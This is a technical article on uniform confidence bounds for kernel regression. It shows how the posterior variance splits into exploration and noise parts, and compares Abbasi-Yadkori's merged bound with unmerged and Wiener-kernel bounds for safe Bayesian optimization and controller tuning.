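# Separating exploration error from noise-induced error in confidence regions for learned functions

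## Estimating an unknown function from noisy data, and the two parts of its error

Regression is the estimation of an unknown function from a finite number of noisy measurements. Many functions can agree at the measured inputs and differ elsewhere, so the measurements may leave part of the function undetermined. This causes *exploration error*, the error that would remain if the measurements at the same inputs had no noise. Noise also shifts the estimate, which produces *noise-induced error*. A *confidence region* is a band around the estimate that contains the true function with a stated probability (or with certainty, if the noise has a known limit), and it must be wide enough to allow for both errors.

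The width of the band matters most when someone acts on it. Suppose an engineer wants to tune the gains of a controller on a real machine, and some gains would drive the machine past its limits. Let f(x) be a safety score for the gain setting x, where f(x) ≤ 0 means that the machine stays within its limits. The engineer does not know f, and each trial returns one noisy reading of it. *Safe Bayesian optimization* searches for the best setting while trying only settings that a confidence region certifies as safe. *Towards safe Bayesian optimization with Wiener kernel regression* (Molodchyk, Teutsch and Faulwasser, 2024) certifies a setting when μ(x) + η(x) ≤ 0, where μ(x) is the estimate and η(x) is the half-width of the band. When no setting passes, the algorithm falls back on one already known to be safe. As long as the band contains f, no trial breaks the limit. But an unnecessarily wide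 band rules out settings that are in fact safe, so the search spreads slowly and may never reach the best setting. Width beyond what the assumptions and the guarantee require is called *conservatism*.

*Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (2026) reports such a search on a physical Furuta pendulum, in which a motor turns a horizontal arm and a pendulum swings freely from the arm's end. The search tuned two entries of the feedback vector, with limits on the angles as the safety constraints. It started from one pair of values known to be safe, 0.23 and 0.40, and ran for 20 iterations, with one run of the pendulum per iteration. The set of certified settings grew outwards from the starting pair, performance improved, and no run broke the limits.

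According to the review *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026), the most popular way to find the safe set dates from 2015 and uses the band μ(x) ± βσ(x). The regression method computes both the estimate μ(x) and its standard deviation σ(x), and β sets the band's width. σ(x) includes both exploration error and noise-induced error.

### Measurements, kernels and the norm bound

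The data are t pairs of inputs and outputs, with

y_i = f(x_i) + M_i,

where M_i is the noise in measurement i. The noise has mean zero, and the usual assumption is that it is *sub-Gaussian*: its tails are no heavier than those of a Gaussian with a given variance σ_M², the *variance proxy*. In symbols, the average of exp(λM_i) is at most exp(λ²σ_M²/2) for every number λ. Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.1 satisfies this with σ_M = 0.1, and so does any zero-mean noise that never leaves the interval from −0.1 to 0.1.

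Measurements at a few inputs give no information about f elsewhere unless we assume something about f. Here we make that assumption by choosing a *kernel*, a function k(x,x′) that sets how strongly the values of f at two inputs are related. A kernel must be symmetric, and the double sum of c_i c_j k(x_i,x_j) must be nonnegative for any inputs and coefficients. The running example uses k(x,x′) = exp(−(x−x′)²). This kernel equals 1 at distance 0, about 0.37 at distance 1 and about 0.018 at distance 2, so a measurement gives almost no information about the function two units away.

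Every kernel comes with a set of functions, its *reproducing kernel Hilbert space* or RKHS. Kanagawa, Hennig and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*, construct it explicitly. Write k(·,x) for the bump that the kernel forms around x. The space holds all weighted sums of such bumps, f = a₁k(·,x₁) + … + a_n k(·,x_n), together with the limits of such sums. The squared norm ‖f‖² of a weighted sum is the double sum of a_i a_j k(x_i,x_j). The space also has an inner product, and taking the inner product of f with the bump at x returns the value of f there:

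f(x) = ⟨f, k(·,x)⟩.

This is the *reproducing property*, and the main proof below rests on it.

The norm measures how complex a function is, and the standard assumption is that it has a known upper bound, ‖f‖ ≤ B. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives |f(x)| ≤ B√k(x,x), so in the example, where B = 5, the function stays between −5 and 5. The bound also limits how fast the function can change. A function that equals 1 at two inputs 0.2 apart can have a norm as small as 1.01. A function that equals 1 at one of those inputs and −1 at the other needs a norm of at least 7.1, so B = 5 rules it out.

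### The estimate and its reported variance

*Kernel ridge regression* chooses, among all functions g in the RKHS, the one that minimizes

Σ (g(x_i) − y_i)² + ϱ²‖g‖².

The sum rewards a close fit to the data and the other term penalizes complexity. The *ridge parameter* ϱ sets the balance, and a larger ϱ gives a smoother estimate. Let K be the t × t matrix of kernel values between the measured inputs, and let k(x) be the vector of kernel values between those inputs and a new input x. The minimizer is then a weighted sum of the measured outputs,

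μ(x) = yᵀh(x), with the *weight vector* h(x) = (K + ϱ²I)⁻¹k(x).

*Gaussian process regression* reaches the same estimate by another route. It treats f as a random function whose values at any finite set of inputs follow a joint Gaussian distribution, with covariances that the kernel supplies, and it computes the distribution of f given the data. Kimeldorf and Wahba showed in 1970 that the mean of this distribution equals the ridge estimate when ϱ² is the noise variance. That is why authors so often set ϱ = σ_M, and the example does the same, with both equal to 0.1. Gaussian process regression also supplies the *posterior variance*,

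σ²(x) = k(x,x) − k(x)ᵀ(K + ϱ²I)⁻¹k(x).

Both h(x) and σ²(x) depend only on where the measurements are taken, not on the outputs y. Even a very surprising output therefore changes the estimate but not σ(x).

Kanagawa and colleagues prove a general equivalence that justifies combining σ(x), which belongs to a model with a random f, with B, which belongs to a model where f is fixed. For any linear quantity, such as the error of a fixed weighted sum of function values, the root-mean-square size under the Gaussian process equals the largest absolute size over RKHS functions of norm 1. The two models still differ because, as Kanagawa and colleagues also recall, a random draw from a Gaussian process lies outside the RKHS of its own kernel with probability one whenever that space has infinitely many dimensions.

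### Pointwise and uniform regions

A confidence region has the form μ(x) ± η(x), and it can keep its promise in a weaker or a stronger sense. A *pointwise* region satisfies

for every x: P( |f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ η(x) ) ≥ 1 − δ,

while a *uniform* region satisfies

P( |f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ η(x) for every x ) ≥ 1 − δ.

Pointwise and uniform guarantees differ in whether "for every x" stands outside or inside the probability statement. With δ = 0.001, a pointwise region may fail at any given input with probability up to 0.001. If failures at that rate were independent across a thousand inputs, the chance of at least one would be about 63 percent. Failures at neighbouring inputs tend to occur together, so the true figure is usually lower, but the pointwise guarantee does not determine how much lower. For a uniform region, the probability of failure at one or more inputs is at most 0.001.

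Someone tuning a controller searches the whole range of settings for one that passes, and may pick a setting that passes only because the band is wrong there. Teutsch, Molodchyk and colleagues (2026), in *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise*, therefore treat uniformity as crucial for safety, and require it over all inputs and all numbers of measurements. Before comparing the widths of two bands, one has to check whether each is uniform, since a pointwise band can be narrower just because its guarantee is weaker.

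### Splitting the error

Collect the noise-free outputs f(x₁), …, f(x_t) in a vector **f** and the noise in a vector M, so that y = **f** + M. The estimate is linear in y, and so it splits into **f**ᵀh(x) and Mᵀh(x). The triangle inequality gives

|f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ |f(x) − **f**ᵀh(x)| + |Mᵀh(x)|.

The term |f(x) − **f**ᵀh(x)| is the exploration error, the difference between the true value and the estimate that the same inputs and weights would have produced from noiseless readings. The term |Mᵀh(x)| is the noise-induced error, the absolute value of the weighted sum of the noise that actually occurred.

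Nobody can compute the exploration error, since f is unknown, but the norm bound limits it. Molodchyk and colleagues proved that

|f(x) − **f**ᵀh(x)| ≤ B·σ̃(x), where σ̃²(x) = σ²(x) − ϱ²‖h(x)‖²,

and Teutsch and colleagues later built their uniform bounds on the same step. The proof is short. By the reproducing property, f(x) is the inner product of f with k(·,x), and each noise-free output f(x_i) is the inner product of f with k(·,x_i). Hence

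f(x) − **f**ᵀh(x) = ⟨f, r⟩, with r = k(·,x) − Σ h_i(x) k(·,x_i).

The function r is what remains of the bump at x after one subtracts the weighted bumps at the measured inputs. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the exploration error is at most ‖f‖·‖r‖, which is at most B‖r‖. It remains to compute ‖r‖. Expanding the square, and writing h for h(x), gives

‖r‖² = k(x,x) − 2k(x)ᵀh + hᵀKh.

Now (K + ϱ²I)h = k(x) by the definition of h, so Kh = k(x) − ϱ²h, and therefore hᵀKh = k(x)ᵀh − ϱ²‖h‖². Substituting this leaves

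‖r‖² = k(x,x) − k(x)ᵀh − ϱ²‖h‖² = σ²(x) − ϱ²‖h‖²,

which is σ̃²(x), as claimed.

The bound cannot be improved without further assumptions about f. Cauchy–Schwarz holds with equality when f is a multiple of r, so some function of norm B has an exploration error of exactly B·σ̃(x).

Read from right to left, the identity takes the posterior variance apart:

σ²(x) = σ̃²(x) + ϱ²‖h(x)‖².

The summand σ̃² is the exploration part and the summand ϱ²‖h‖² is the noise part, so the two parts add as squares. For independent noise of variance σ_M², the noise-induced error Mᵀh(x) has variance σ_M²‖h(x)‖², which equals the noise part when ϱ = σ_M. With another choice of ϱ, the identity still holds algebraically, but ϱ²‖h‖² is no longer the variance of this error.

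The weights h(x) also make this sum as small as possible. For any weights w, the corresponding sum is the squared norm of the leftover bump plus ϱ²‖w‖², and setting its derivative to zero gives w = h(x). Kernel ridge regression thus trades one error off against the other, and σ²(x) is the smallest possible total. In a related result, Kanagawa and colleagues show that √(σ²(x) + ϱ²) is the largest possible error in predicting a new noisy reading at an unmeasured input when the squared norms of the function and the noise pattern add up to at most 1. A band that multiplies σ(x) by a single factor, as Abbasi-Yadkori's widely used bound does, scales both parts of the error together.

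The exploration error in the split above includes a smoothing bias from the ridge term. This error is computed as if the readings were perfect, but with the same ϱ, which was chosen to handle noise, so the estimate still falls a little short of the measured values. An older result covers noise-free data with ϱ = 0, where the estimate passes exactly through the measured values and the exploration error at a measured input is zero.

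### One measured point, worked through

With a single measurement at x₁ = 0 and the kernel, B and ϱ given above, the matrix K is the number 1, and h(x) = k(x,0)/1.01.

At the measured input, k = 1 and h = 0.9901. The posterior variance is 1 − 1/1.01 = 0.00990, so σ = 0.0995. The noise part is ϱh = 0.0990, and the exploration part is √(0.00990 − 0.00980) = 0.0099. The exploration part equals 1 − h because the leftover bump here is (1 − h)k(·,0). About 99 percent of the posterior variance at this input comes from noise.

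At distance 2 the kernel value is e⁻⁴ = 0.0183 and h = 0.0181. The noise part is 0.0018 and the exploration part is 0.9998, so nearly all of the variance now comes from exploration. This is because the estimate at distance 2 gives the measurement, and therefore its noise, a weight of under two percent.

Repeating a measurement at the same input reduces the noise part but barely changes the exploration part far from that input. With N measurements, each has weight k(x,0)/(N + 0.01). For N = 100, the noise part at the measured input is 0.1 × 10/100.01, or 0.0100, a tenth of what it was. The exploration part at distance 2 changes only in the eighth decimal place. Taking one additional measurement at distance 2 instead reduces the exploration part there from 0.9998 to 0.0099.

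| Measurements | Input considered | σ | Exploration part σ̃ | Noise part ϱ‖h‖ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 at x = 0 | x = 0 | 0.0995 | 0.0099 | 0.0990 |
| 1 at x = 0 | x = 2 | 0.9998 | 0.9998 | 0.0018 |
| 100 at x = 0 | x = 0 | 0.0100 | 0.0001 | 0.0100 |
| 100 at x = 0 | x = 2 | 0.9998 | 0.9998 | 0.0002 |
| 1 at x = 0, 1 at x = 2 | x = 2 | 0.0995 | 0.0099 | 0.0990 |

A confidence region also requires multiplying the exploration part by B and the noise part by a factor that depends on δ. With B = 5, the exploration error at distance 2 can reach 4.999, almost the full range of the function, whereas the naive band μ ± σ allows an error of only about 1. Teutsch and colleagues give a regression example with the same parameters and several data points, in which μ ± σ does not always cover the true function.

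At the measured input, the exploration error can reach 5 × 0.0099 = 0.0495. The function f = 5k(·,0) attains this error, since its value at zero is 5 while the noise-free estimate is 4.9505. This error is the smoothing bias. For B = 5 the ridge term makes a poor trade-off, because it lowers the standard deviation of the noise-induced error only from 0.1 to 0.099 and adds a possible bias half as large as that standard deviation. The total that the weights minimize does not include B, which in effect sets B to 1. One can choose a smaller ϱ, as Teutsch and colleagues note, but this changes the estimate as well as the band, and makes the calculation more sensitive to noise when the measured inputs lie close together.

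Faulwasser and Molodchyk (2023), in *Wiener Chaos in Kernel Regression*, found the same pattern with more data. They learned a cubic function on the interval from −5 to 5 under Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1, using two, three or five evenly spaced inputs with 1, 5 or 25 readings at each. Their kernel had a length scale of 3.59, which is roughly the distance over which a reading affects the estimate. With two inputs, extra readings narrowed the band for the noise part, but the band from the full posterior variance stayed wide between the inputs. With five inputs, the gaps were 2.5, shorter than the length scale, and the two bands coincided. Almost all the remaining uncertainty then came from noise, and extra readings greatly improved the estimate. An engineer who sees only σ(x) cannot tell which situation holds, or therefore whether to repeat old trials or try new settings.

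### Why "epistemic" and "aleatoric" fit this split badly

Writers on machine learning usually divide uncertainty into *aleatoric* uncertainty, which is randomness that no amount of data removes, and *epistemic* uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge and can be reduced with more data. Noise-induced error seems to correspond to the first and exploration error to the second, and Molodchyk and colleagues describe their result as a separation of the two.

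Noise-induced error, however, is reducible. In the table it fell to a tenth after a hundred readings. Faulwasser and Molodchyk prove that, in general, the variance of the noise-induced error at an input with N readings is at most σ_M²/N, whatever other data there are. Repetition cannot reduce the noise in the next reading. The variance of that reading around the estimate is σ²(x) + σ_M², so at the measured input the standard deviation is 0.141 after one reading and 0.1005 after a hundred, and it can never go below 0.1. Only the noise in the next reading should be called aleatoric, and it plays no part in a confidence region for f, because the region has to contain the function but need not contain future readings. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) corrects a similar mistake about counting experiments. Physicists sometimes call the error bar on an estimated event rate aleatoric, but it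 is epistemic, because it shrinks as the counts accumulate and concerns the estimate of a parameter rather than the randomness of single events.

The word "epistemic" can also mislead. In an influential 2021 survey, Hüllermeier and Waegeman took the posterior variance of a Gaussian process as the epistemic uncertainty and the noise variance σ_M² as the aleatoric. Faulwasser and Molodchyk observe that the posterior variance also depends on σ_M², because the method infers f from noisy data. At the measured input in the example, it comes almost entirely from noise. They describe this noise part as the effect of aleatoric uncertainty in the data on the epistemic uncertainty of the learned model. That description is accurate, but it uses both words for a single term, so the words do little to distinguish the two parts of the error.

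The phrase "more data" also leaves open where the data come from. In *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, Young (2026) constructs a case with two possible inputs and a hidden fair coin. Every training example is at input 0, where the labels are independent coin flips that carry no information about the hidden coin. At input 1, the label equals the hidden coin. The label at input 1 therefore has one bit of uncertainty, all of it epistemic by the standard measure. No amount of further training data at input 0 reduces this uncertainty, but one observation at input 1 removes it. Young concludes that reducibility depends on both the uncertainty and the permitted way of collecting data, and divides epistemic uncertainty according to whether more of the same data would remove it or only data from elsewhere would.

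The running example has nearly the same structure, since a hundred readings at zero barely improve the estimate at distance 2. Young's case is extreme, however. When a small share η of the training data falls on input 1, the uncertainty does decline, and the number of examples needed grows roughly as 1/η. In practice, whether more data can reduce exploration error depends on how often the data fall in the region in question, and a safety rule may prevent sampling there entirely.

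*Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) also makes the terms relative, arguing that uncertainty is reducible only with respect to a stated resource, such as more data, additional features or a richer class of models. *Position* (2025), a paper about uncertainty in language-model agents, describes a dispute over error that comes from a badly chosen class of models. One school calls this error aleatoric because it is irreducible within that class, while another points out that a better class would remove it. In regression with a fixed kernel and a fixed B, that dispute does not arise as long as both assumptions are true. The resources are then readings at the same inputs, which reduce noise-induced error, and readings at new inputs, which reduce exploration error. But repeated readings can also reduce exploration error. In the table, the hundred repeated readings cut the exploration part at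 the measured input from 0.0099 to 0.0001, because the ridge term has less influence on the estimate as readings accumulate.

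## Abbasi-Yadkori's bound, which puts both parts under one multiplier

A band of the form μ(x) ± βσ(x) carries a guarantee only if β comes from a theorem. For sub-Gaussian noise, researchers often use one that Teutsch and colleagues also take as their baseline. It comes from Yasin Abbasi-Yadkori's doctoral thesis, which appeared in 2012 and which most papers cite under 2013. With probability at least 1 − δ,

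|f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ β·σ(x), where β = B + (σ_M/ϱ)·√( ln det(I + K/ϱ²) + 2 ln(1/δ) ),

for all inputs x and all numbers of measurements at once. The multiplier β contains the norm bound B, which limits the exploration error, and a second term for the noise. Both terms then share the factor σ(x).

### From bandit problems to a computable multiplier

Bounds of this kind grew out of research on *bandit problems*, in which a learner repeatedly chooses an option, receives a noisy reward and tries to maximize its total reward. Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues (2009), in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting*, studied a rule that always picks the input with the highest μ(x) + βσ(x), which required a valid β.

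Abbasi-Yadkori's proof combines the two parts of the error in its first step. It uses a second norm on the same function space, with square ‖g‖² + Σ g(x_i)²/ϱ², which also penalizes large values at the measured inputs. The posterior covariance is the kernel for this norm, so the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds |f(x) − μ(x)| by σ(x) times the norm of f − μ. The factor σ(x) therefore multiplies the norm of the whole error before the proof considers the noise.

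We still need to bound the norm of f − μ. Srinivas and colleagues showed that, with high probability, it stays below √(2‖f‖² + 300γ ln³(t/δ)), where t is one more than the number of measurements. Here γ is the *maximum information gain*, the largest value of ½ ln det(I + K/ϱ²) over all choices of t inputs. The theorem also requires that the noise never exceed a fixed limit in magnitude. If that limit is 0.1 in the running example, the multiplier after one measurement is about 780, for a function that lies between −5 and 5.

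Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017), in *On Kernelized Multi-armed Bandits*, allowed sub-Gaussian noise and reduced the multiplier to B + σ_M√(2(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ))). As stated, their theorem sets ϱ² slightly above 1, so it does not cover the example, where ϱ = 0.1. They extended a 2011 inequality by Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári from functions with finitely many features to functions with infinitely many. *On the Sublinear Regret of GP-UCB* (2023) calls their result perhaps the best known of its type.

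The thesis, however, already contained the results needed for kernels. In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) combined one of the thesis's theorems with a later remark to obtain the bound at the head of this section, which is sharper than the 2017 result. They add that machine learning researchers seldom used this bound and have since rediscovered it.

The thesis bound has the practical advantage of needing no γ. Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe (2021), in *Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression*, had made the same improvement to Chowdhury and Gopalan's theorem. They argued that a controller needs its band only after the data are in, so it can compute the determinant for the measured inputs instead of allowing for the worst possible inputs.

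Two papers print the formula with errors. The 2024 paper omits the square root on the determinant in one place, which doubles the ln det term, but its next line is correct. The 2021 paper omits the division by ϱ. With B = 0 and the example's other values, that omission would give a half-width of 0.038 at the measured input, where the noise-induced error has a standard deviation of 0.099.

### The derivation

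As before, the error splits into an exploration error of at most Bσ̃(x) and a noise-induced error |Mᵀh(x)|. Since σ̃(x) is never larger than σ(x), the exploration error is also at most Bσ(x), which is the first half of the bound.

The noise-induced error is harder, because a uniform band must control the sum Mᵀh(x) for every x, and there are infinitely many of them. Cauchy–Schwarz reduces the task to controlling a single random number. Write A = K(K + ϱ²I)⁻¹, and assume that K has an inverse. Then

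|Mᵀh(x)| ≤ √(MᵀAM) · √(h(x)ᵀA⁻¹h(x)).

The factor √(MᵀAM) contains the noise but not x, and the other factor contains x but not the noise. Inserting the definition of h(x) into the latter gives

ϱ²·h(x)ᵀA⁻¹h(x) = k(x)ᵀK⁻¹k(x) − k(x)ᵀ(K + ϱ²I)⁻¹k(x) = σ²(x) − σ₀²(x),

where σ₀²(x) = k(x,x) − k(x)ᵀK⁻¹k(x) is the posterior variance for ϱ = 0, the variance that perfect readings at the same inputs would leave. Dropping σ₀² leaves the simpler limit

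|Mᵀh(x)| ≤ (σ(x)/ϱ) · √(MᵀAM).

Chowdhury and Gopalan reach the corresponding inequality for ϱ = 1 directly, by applying Cauchy–Schwarz in the function space, and σ₀ never appears.

It remains to bound MᵀAM. This is awkward when the learner chooses each input in the light of earlier readings, since the matrix A then depends on the noise too. A *self-normalized* inequality deals with this by measuring the noise on a scale that the same inputs determine. The assumption is that each M_i is sub-Gaussian given everything that happened before it. Take any fixed function g and define

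D_t(g) = exp( Σ g(x_i)M_i/σ_M − ½ Σ g(x_i)² ),

with both sums running over the first t measurements. Each new measurement multiplies D_t(g) by a factor whose average, given the past, is at most 1. This is the sub-Gaussian condition with λ = g(x_i)/σ_M, and it holds for adaptive inputs because the learner has already fixed x_i when the noise M_i occurs. A nonnegative process with this property is a *supermartingale*, and it behaves like the wealth of a gambler who never gets a favourable bet. If the gambler starts with 1, the probability of ever reaching 1/δ is at most δ, a result known as Ville's inequality.

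No single g gives a useful bound on MᵀAM, so the proof averages D_t(g) over functions g drawn from a Gaussian process with kernel k/ϱ². Chowdhury and Gopalan use this averaging step as well. The average is again a supermartingale that starts at 1, and a Gaussian integral gives its value:

det(I + K/ϱ²)^(−1/2) · exp( MᵀAM / (2σ_M²) ).

With probability at least 1 − δ this stays below 1/δ forever. Taking logarithms gives

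MᵀAM ≤ σ_M² ( ln det(I + K/ϱ²) + 2 ln(1/δ) ) for every t,

and inserting this into the previous inequality completes the bound. The guarantee holds for all x without further work, because the only random quantity left after Cauchy–Schwarz does not involve x.

### Three sources of width

Three separate features make the band wide, and only two of them come from merging.

One is that the exploration term uses σ, where σ̃ would do. This matters most at measured inputs. At the measured input in the example, Bσ is 0.498, while the exploration error cannot exceed 0.0495.

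Another is the factor σ in the noise term. Far from the data, the weights h(x) are tiny, but σ(x) is largest. With no measurements, and so no noise, the formula still gives a half-width of 8.72, of which 3.72 is for noise. After one measurement, the half-width at distance 2 is 9.29. The band there is almost twice as wide as the range |f(x)| ≤ 5, which the assumption B = 5 implies before any data. The noise term at that input is 4.29, more than two thousand times the standard deviation of the noise-induced error.

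The derivation shows how to avoid both losses without touching the multiplier. If one keeps σ̃ in the exploration term and does not drop σ₀, the same steps give the half-width

Bσ̃(x) + (σ_M/ϱ)·√( ln det(I + K/ϱ²) + 2 ln(1/δ) ) · √(σ²(x) − σ₀²(x)).

This band requires the same assumptions and has the same guarantee, including for adaptive inputs. The table compares it with the merged band for one measurement.

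| Distance from the measurement | Merged: exploration term | Merged: noise term | Merged: half-width | Unmerged: exploration term | Unmerged: noise term | Unmerged: half-width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.498 | 0.427 | 0.925 | 0.0495 | 0.427 | 0.477 |
| 0.5 | 3.16 | 2.71 | 5.87 | 3.14 | 0.33 | 3.47 |
| 2 | 5.00 | 4.29 | 9.29 | 5.00 | 0.01 | 5.01 |

Merging accounts for about half of the merged band's width at the measured input and nearly half at distance 2. The excess is in the exploration term near the measurement and in the noise term far from it. The merged half-width exceeds 5 at every input more than 0.41 from the measurement, while the unmerged half-width exceeds 5 only beyond 1.33 and always stays below 5.02. Truncating the merged band to the interval from −5 to 5 would remove the absurd values far from the measurement but leave much of the excess near it.

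The gain in the noise term depends on gaps in the data. Where measured inputs lie close together, perfect readings would determine the function almost completely, so σ₀ is near zero and keeping σ₀ changes little. The gain in the exploration term lasts longer. After a hundred readings at zero, the merged half-width there is 0.098, still about twice the unmerged half-width of 0.048.

The remaining source of width is the multiplier, which grows with the data. Its noise part is 4.29 after one measurement, whereas a single Gaussian variable stays within 3.29 standard deviations with probability 0.999. A hundred readings raise it to 21.8 if their inputs are far apart, but only to 4.80 if they share the same input, because repetition adds little to the determinant. Inputs cannot all be far apart on a bounded domain. Srinivas and colleagues proved that on such a domain, for kernels like the one in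 the example, γ grows no faster than (ln t)^(d+1), where d is the number of input dimensions. With one dimension, the multiplier therefore grows at most in proportion to ln t.

Merging does not cause this growth, which also appears in the unmerged band in the table. The larger multiplier makes the guarantee hold for every input at every moment, even when earlier noise influences where the learner measures next. Whether adaptive data require so large a multiplier is a separate question. Part of a separated pointwise bound's advantage over Abbasi-Yadkori's therefore comes from guaranteeing less.

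### A halfway case

The 2021 paper by Fiedler and colleagues also contains a bound that separates the noise term but leaves the exploration term as it was. Its half-width is

Bσ(x) + σ_M‖h(x)‖ · √( t + 2√(t ln(1/δ)) + 2 ln(1/δ) ).

The bound combines Cauchy–Schwarz, |Mᵀh(x)| ≤ ‖M‖·‖h(x)‖, with an upper limit on the length of the noise vector M. It requires inputs fixed in advance and independent noise, and it holds for all x but only for one number of measurements t. These conditions are narrower than Abbasi-Yadkori's, so part of any improvement may come from them.

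The noise term now has the right shape. At distance 2 in the example, the noise term is 0.008 instead of 4.29, which reduces the half-width from 9.29 to 5.01. At the measured input, the half-width is 0.941, slightly more than the merged bound's 0.925. The exploration term still contains σ, and the noise multiplier, 4.48, is a little larger than Abbasi-Yadkori's.

The weakness shows with more data. Every new reading adds its own noise, so the length of M grows like √t, and the multiplier grows with it, to 12.9 after a hundred readings and 34.4 after a thousand. If all hundred readings are at zero, the noise term there is 0.129, compared with 0.048 in the merged bound and a true standard deviation of 0.010. More readings at zero hardly help, because ‖h(x)‖ shrinks like 1/√t while the multiplier grows like √t, so the noise term never falls below about σ_M = 0.1. The actual error vanishes as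 more readings are averaged, but plain Cauchy–Schwarz has to cover the case in which all the errors point the same way.

Teutsch and colleagues compared the two bounds in a simulation where a controller had to keep the next state of a simple system above a limit without knowing part of the system's dynamics. They measured the share of 1,000 test states in which the controller found an input that the band certified as safe. Abbasi-Yadkori's bound gave the lowest share of any bound tested. The halfway bound did substantially better even with little data, which fits the example, since with few measurements most states are far from any of them.

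### SafeOpt and the multipliers people actually use

*SafeOpt*, by Sui and colleagues, is the 2015 algorithm behind the popular band μ(x) ± βσ(x). As Fiedler and colleagues describe it in 2024, the algorithm maximizes f and counts an input as safe if f(x) is above a threshold. It starts from a few inputs known to be safe and uses a known limit L on how fast f can change. It certifies another input if the lower edge of the band at some safe input, minus L times the distance between the two inputs, is still above the threshold. The algorithm then looks at the safe inputs that might maximize f or enlarge the safe set, and measures f where the band is widest among them.

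In the running example, merging lowers the edge of the band at the measured input by 0.448. The safe region around that input then extends 0.448/L less far, if it extends at all.

The original analysis of SafeOpt relied on the bound by Srinivas and colleagues, which, as Molodchyk and colleagues point out, does not apply to Gaussian noise. Later analyses mostly cite Chowdhury and Gopalan. Fiedler and colleagues knew of no earlier implementation of SafeOpt or its variants that computed its multiplier β from a theorem. Programmers found the theoretical values too large and set β to a constant. Published choices include 2, 3 and 4.

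With such a constant, both errors still share one multiplier, but the guarantee is lost. With β = 2, the half-width in the example is 2.0 at distance 2, where the exploration error alone can reach 5. The 2024 study by Fiedler and colleagues tested this choice on 100 random functions of norm 10, with 10,000 noisy data sets for each. On average, the function left the band somewhere in 2,727 of the 10,000 cases. This count varied widely between functions, with a standard deviation of 3,882. All the data came from the interval between 0 and 1, but the band was checked from −2 to 2. As a result, its half-width was about 2 over much of the range, while functions of norm 10 can reach values up to 10.

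Failures of the band also led to unsafe trials. In 10,000 runs of SafeOpt with β = 2 on another function, 2,862 runs tried at least one unsafe input. The paper also introduces a variant of SafeOpt that computes β from a valid theorem. These results are a reason not to treat all the width of the theoretical bounds as excess. The band needed the exploration term in the unexplored region, and a smaller common multiplier shrinks that term along with the excess.

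### Posterior-variance bounds in recent control work

Control engineers adopted the same construction. In *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning*, Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2019) designed a controller that plans several steps ahead and always keeps a route back to a safe region. They assume that the learned model's error is at most βσ(x), and for functions of bounded norm they set β = B + 4σ_M√(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ)).

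Bounds scaled by the posterior variance were still in use in 2026. The computation needed for Gaussian process regression grows with the cube of the number of measurements. To reduce it, Jagdt, Menn and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Gaussian Process Regression via Deterministic Trigonometric Features*, replaced the kernel with a finite set of sine and cosine functions and proved a uniform bound for the result. Their bound adds a separate term for part of the error from this replacement. It still combines exploration error and noise-induced error under one multiplier of σ(x), with the same square-root term as in Abbasi-Yadkori's bound.

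*Aggressiveness-Aware Learning-based Control of Quadrotor UAVs with Safety Guarantees* (Colombo, Beckers and Giribet, 2026) uses an error bound built from posterior variance and information gain to set the feedback gains of a simulated drone. High gains make the drone react sharply to small deviations, which wastes energy and can be dangerous near people. The paper caps the gains at a level that rises with the bound's largest value in the operating region. That value usually occurs where data are scarce, which is also where merging the two parts inflates the noise term most.

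## The Wiener kernel bound and its test in safe Bayesian optimization

The noise term in Abbasi-Yadkori's bound is large even where noise hardly affects the estimate. Avoiding this requires knowing how much variance noise alone causes in the estimate at each input. Faulwasser and Molodchyk derived this variance in 2023 using a method they call Wiener kernel regression. Molodchyk and colleagues used the variance to build an error bound, presented it at the European Control Conference in 2025, and tested it in safe Bayesian optimization.

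### Noise as a random variable inside the regression

If we knew the noise M_i in each output, we could subtract it before fitting. We do not know it, but we may know its distribution. Faulwasser and Molodchyk therefore subtract a random variable with that distribution. The fitted function then becomes random as well, and they look for the random function G that minimizes

Σ E[(y_i − M_i − G(x_i))²] + ϱ²·E‖G‖².

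They solve this with a *polynomial chaos expansion*, a technique that goes back to a 1938 paper by Norbert Wiener. It writes a random variable V of finite variance as a series

V = v₀ + v₁φ₁(ξ) + v₂φ₂(ξ) + …,

where ξ is a simple random variable, such as a standard Gaussian, and the φ_j are polynomials with mean zero and variance one that are uncorrelated with each other. The mean of V is then v₀, and its variance is v₁² + v₂² + …. For zero-mean Gaussian noise, one term is enough: M_i = σ_M ξ_i.

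The random function has the same form, G = g₀ + g₁ξ₁ + … + g_tξ_t, with one ordinary function g_j for each measurement. When we insert this into the objective, the products of different ξ's average to zero, and the problem falls apart into t + 1 separate ridge regressions. The regression for g₀ uses the measured outputs and returns the usual estimate μ(x). The regression for g_j uses artificial outputs, −σ_M at measurement j and zero everywhere else, and returns −σ_M h_j(x). Therefore

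G(x) = μ(x) − σ_M( h₁(x)ξ₁ + … + h_t(x)ξ_t ),

and the variance of G(x) is

σ_WK²(x) = σ_M²‖h(x)‖².

All these regressions share the matrix K + ϱ²I, so the method costs about as much as Gaussian process regression.

This is the variance of the noise-induced error Mᵀh(x) already given, so the expansion is unnecessary for Gaussian noise. Subtracting zero-mean noise does not improve the estimate either, since μ(x) stays the same. The expansion is useful when the noise is not Gaussian, because it gives the whole distribution of the noise's effect, not only its variance.

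Faulwasser and Molodchyk showed this on the cubic function from their earlier example, in which a system's next state is 0.01x³ − 0.2x² + 0.2x plus noise. They replaced the Gaussian noise with strongly skewed gamma noise of mean 0.5 and variance 1, took one reading at each of five inputs, and drew 5,000 functions from G. The functions' values at x = 0 had a lopsided distribution, which a symmetric Gaussian band cannot represent. This matters for a safety limit because only errors in one direction are dangerous.

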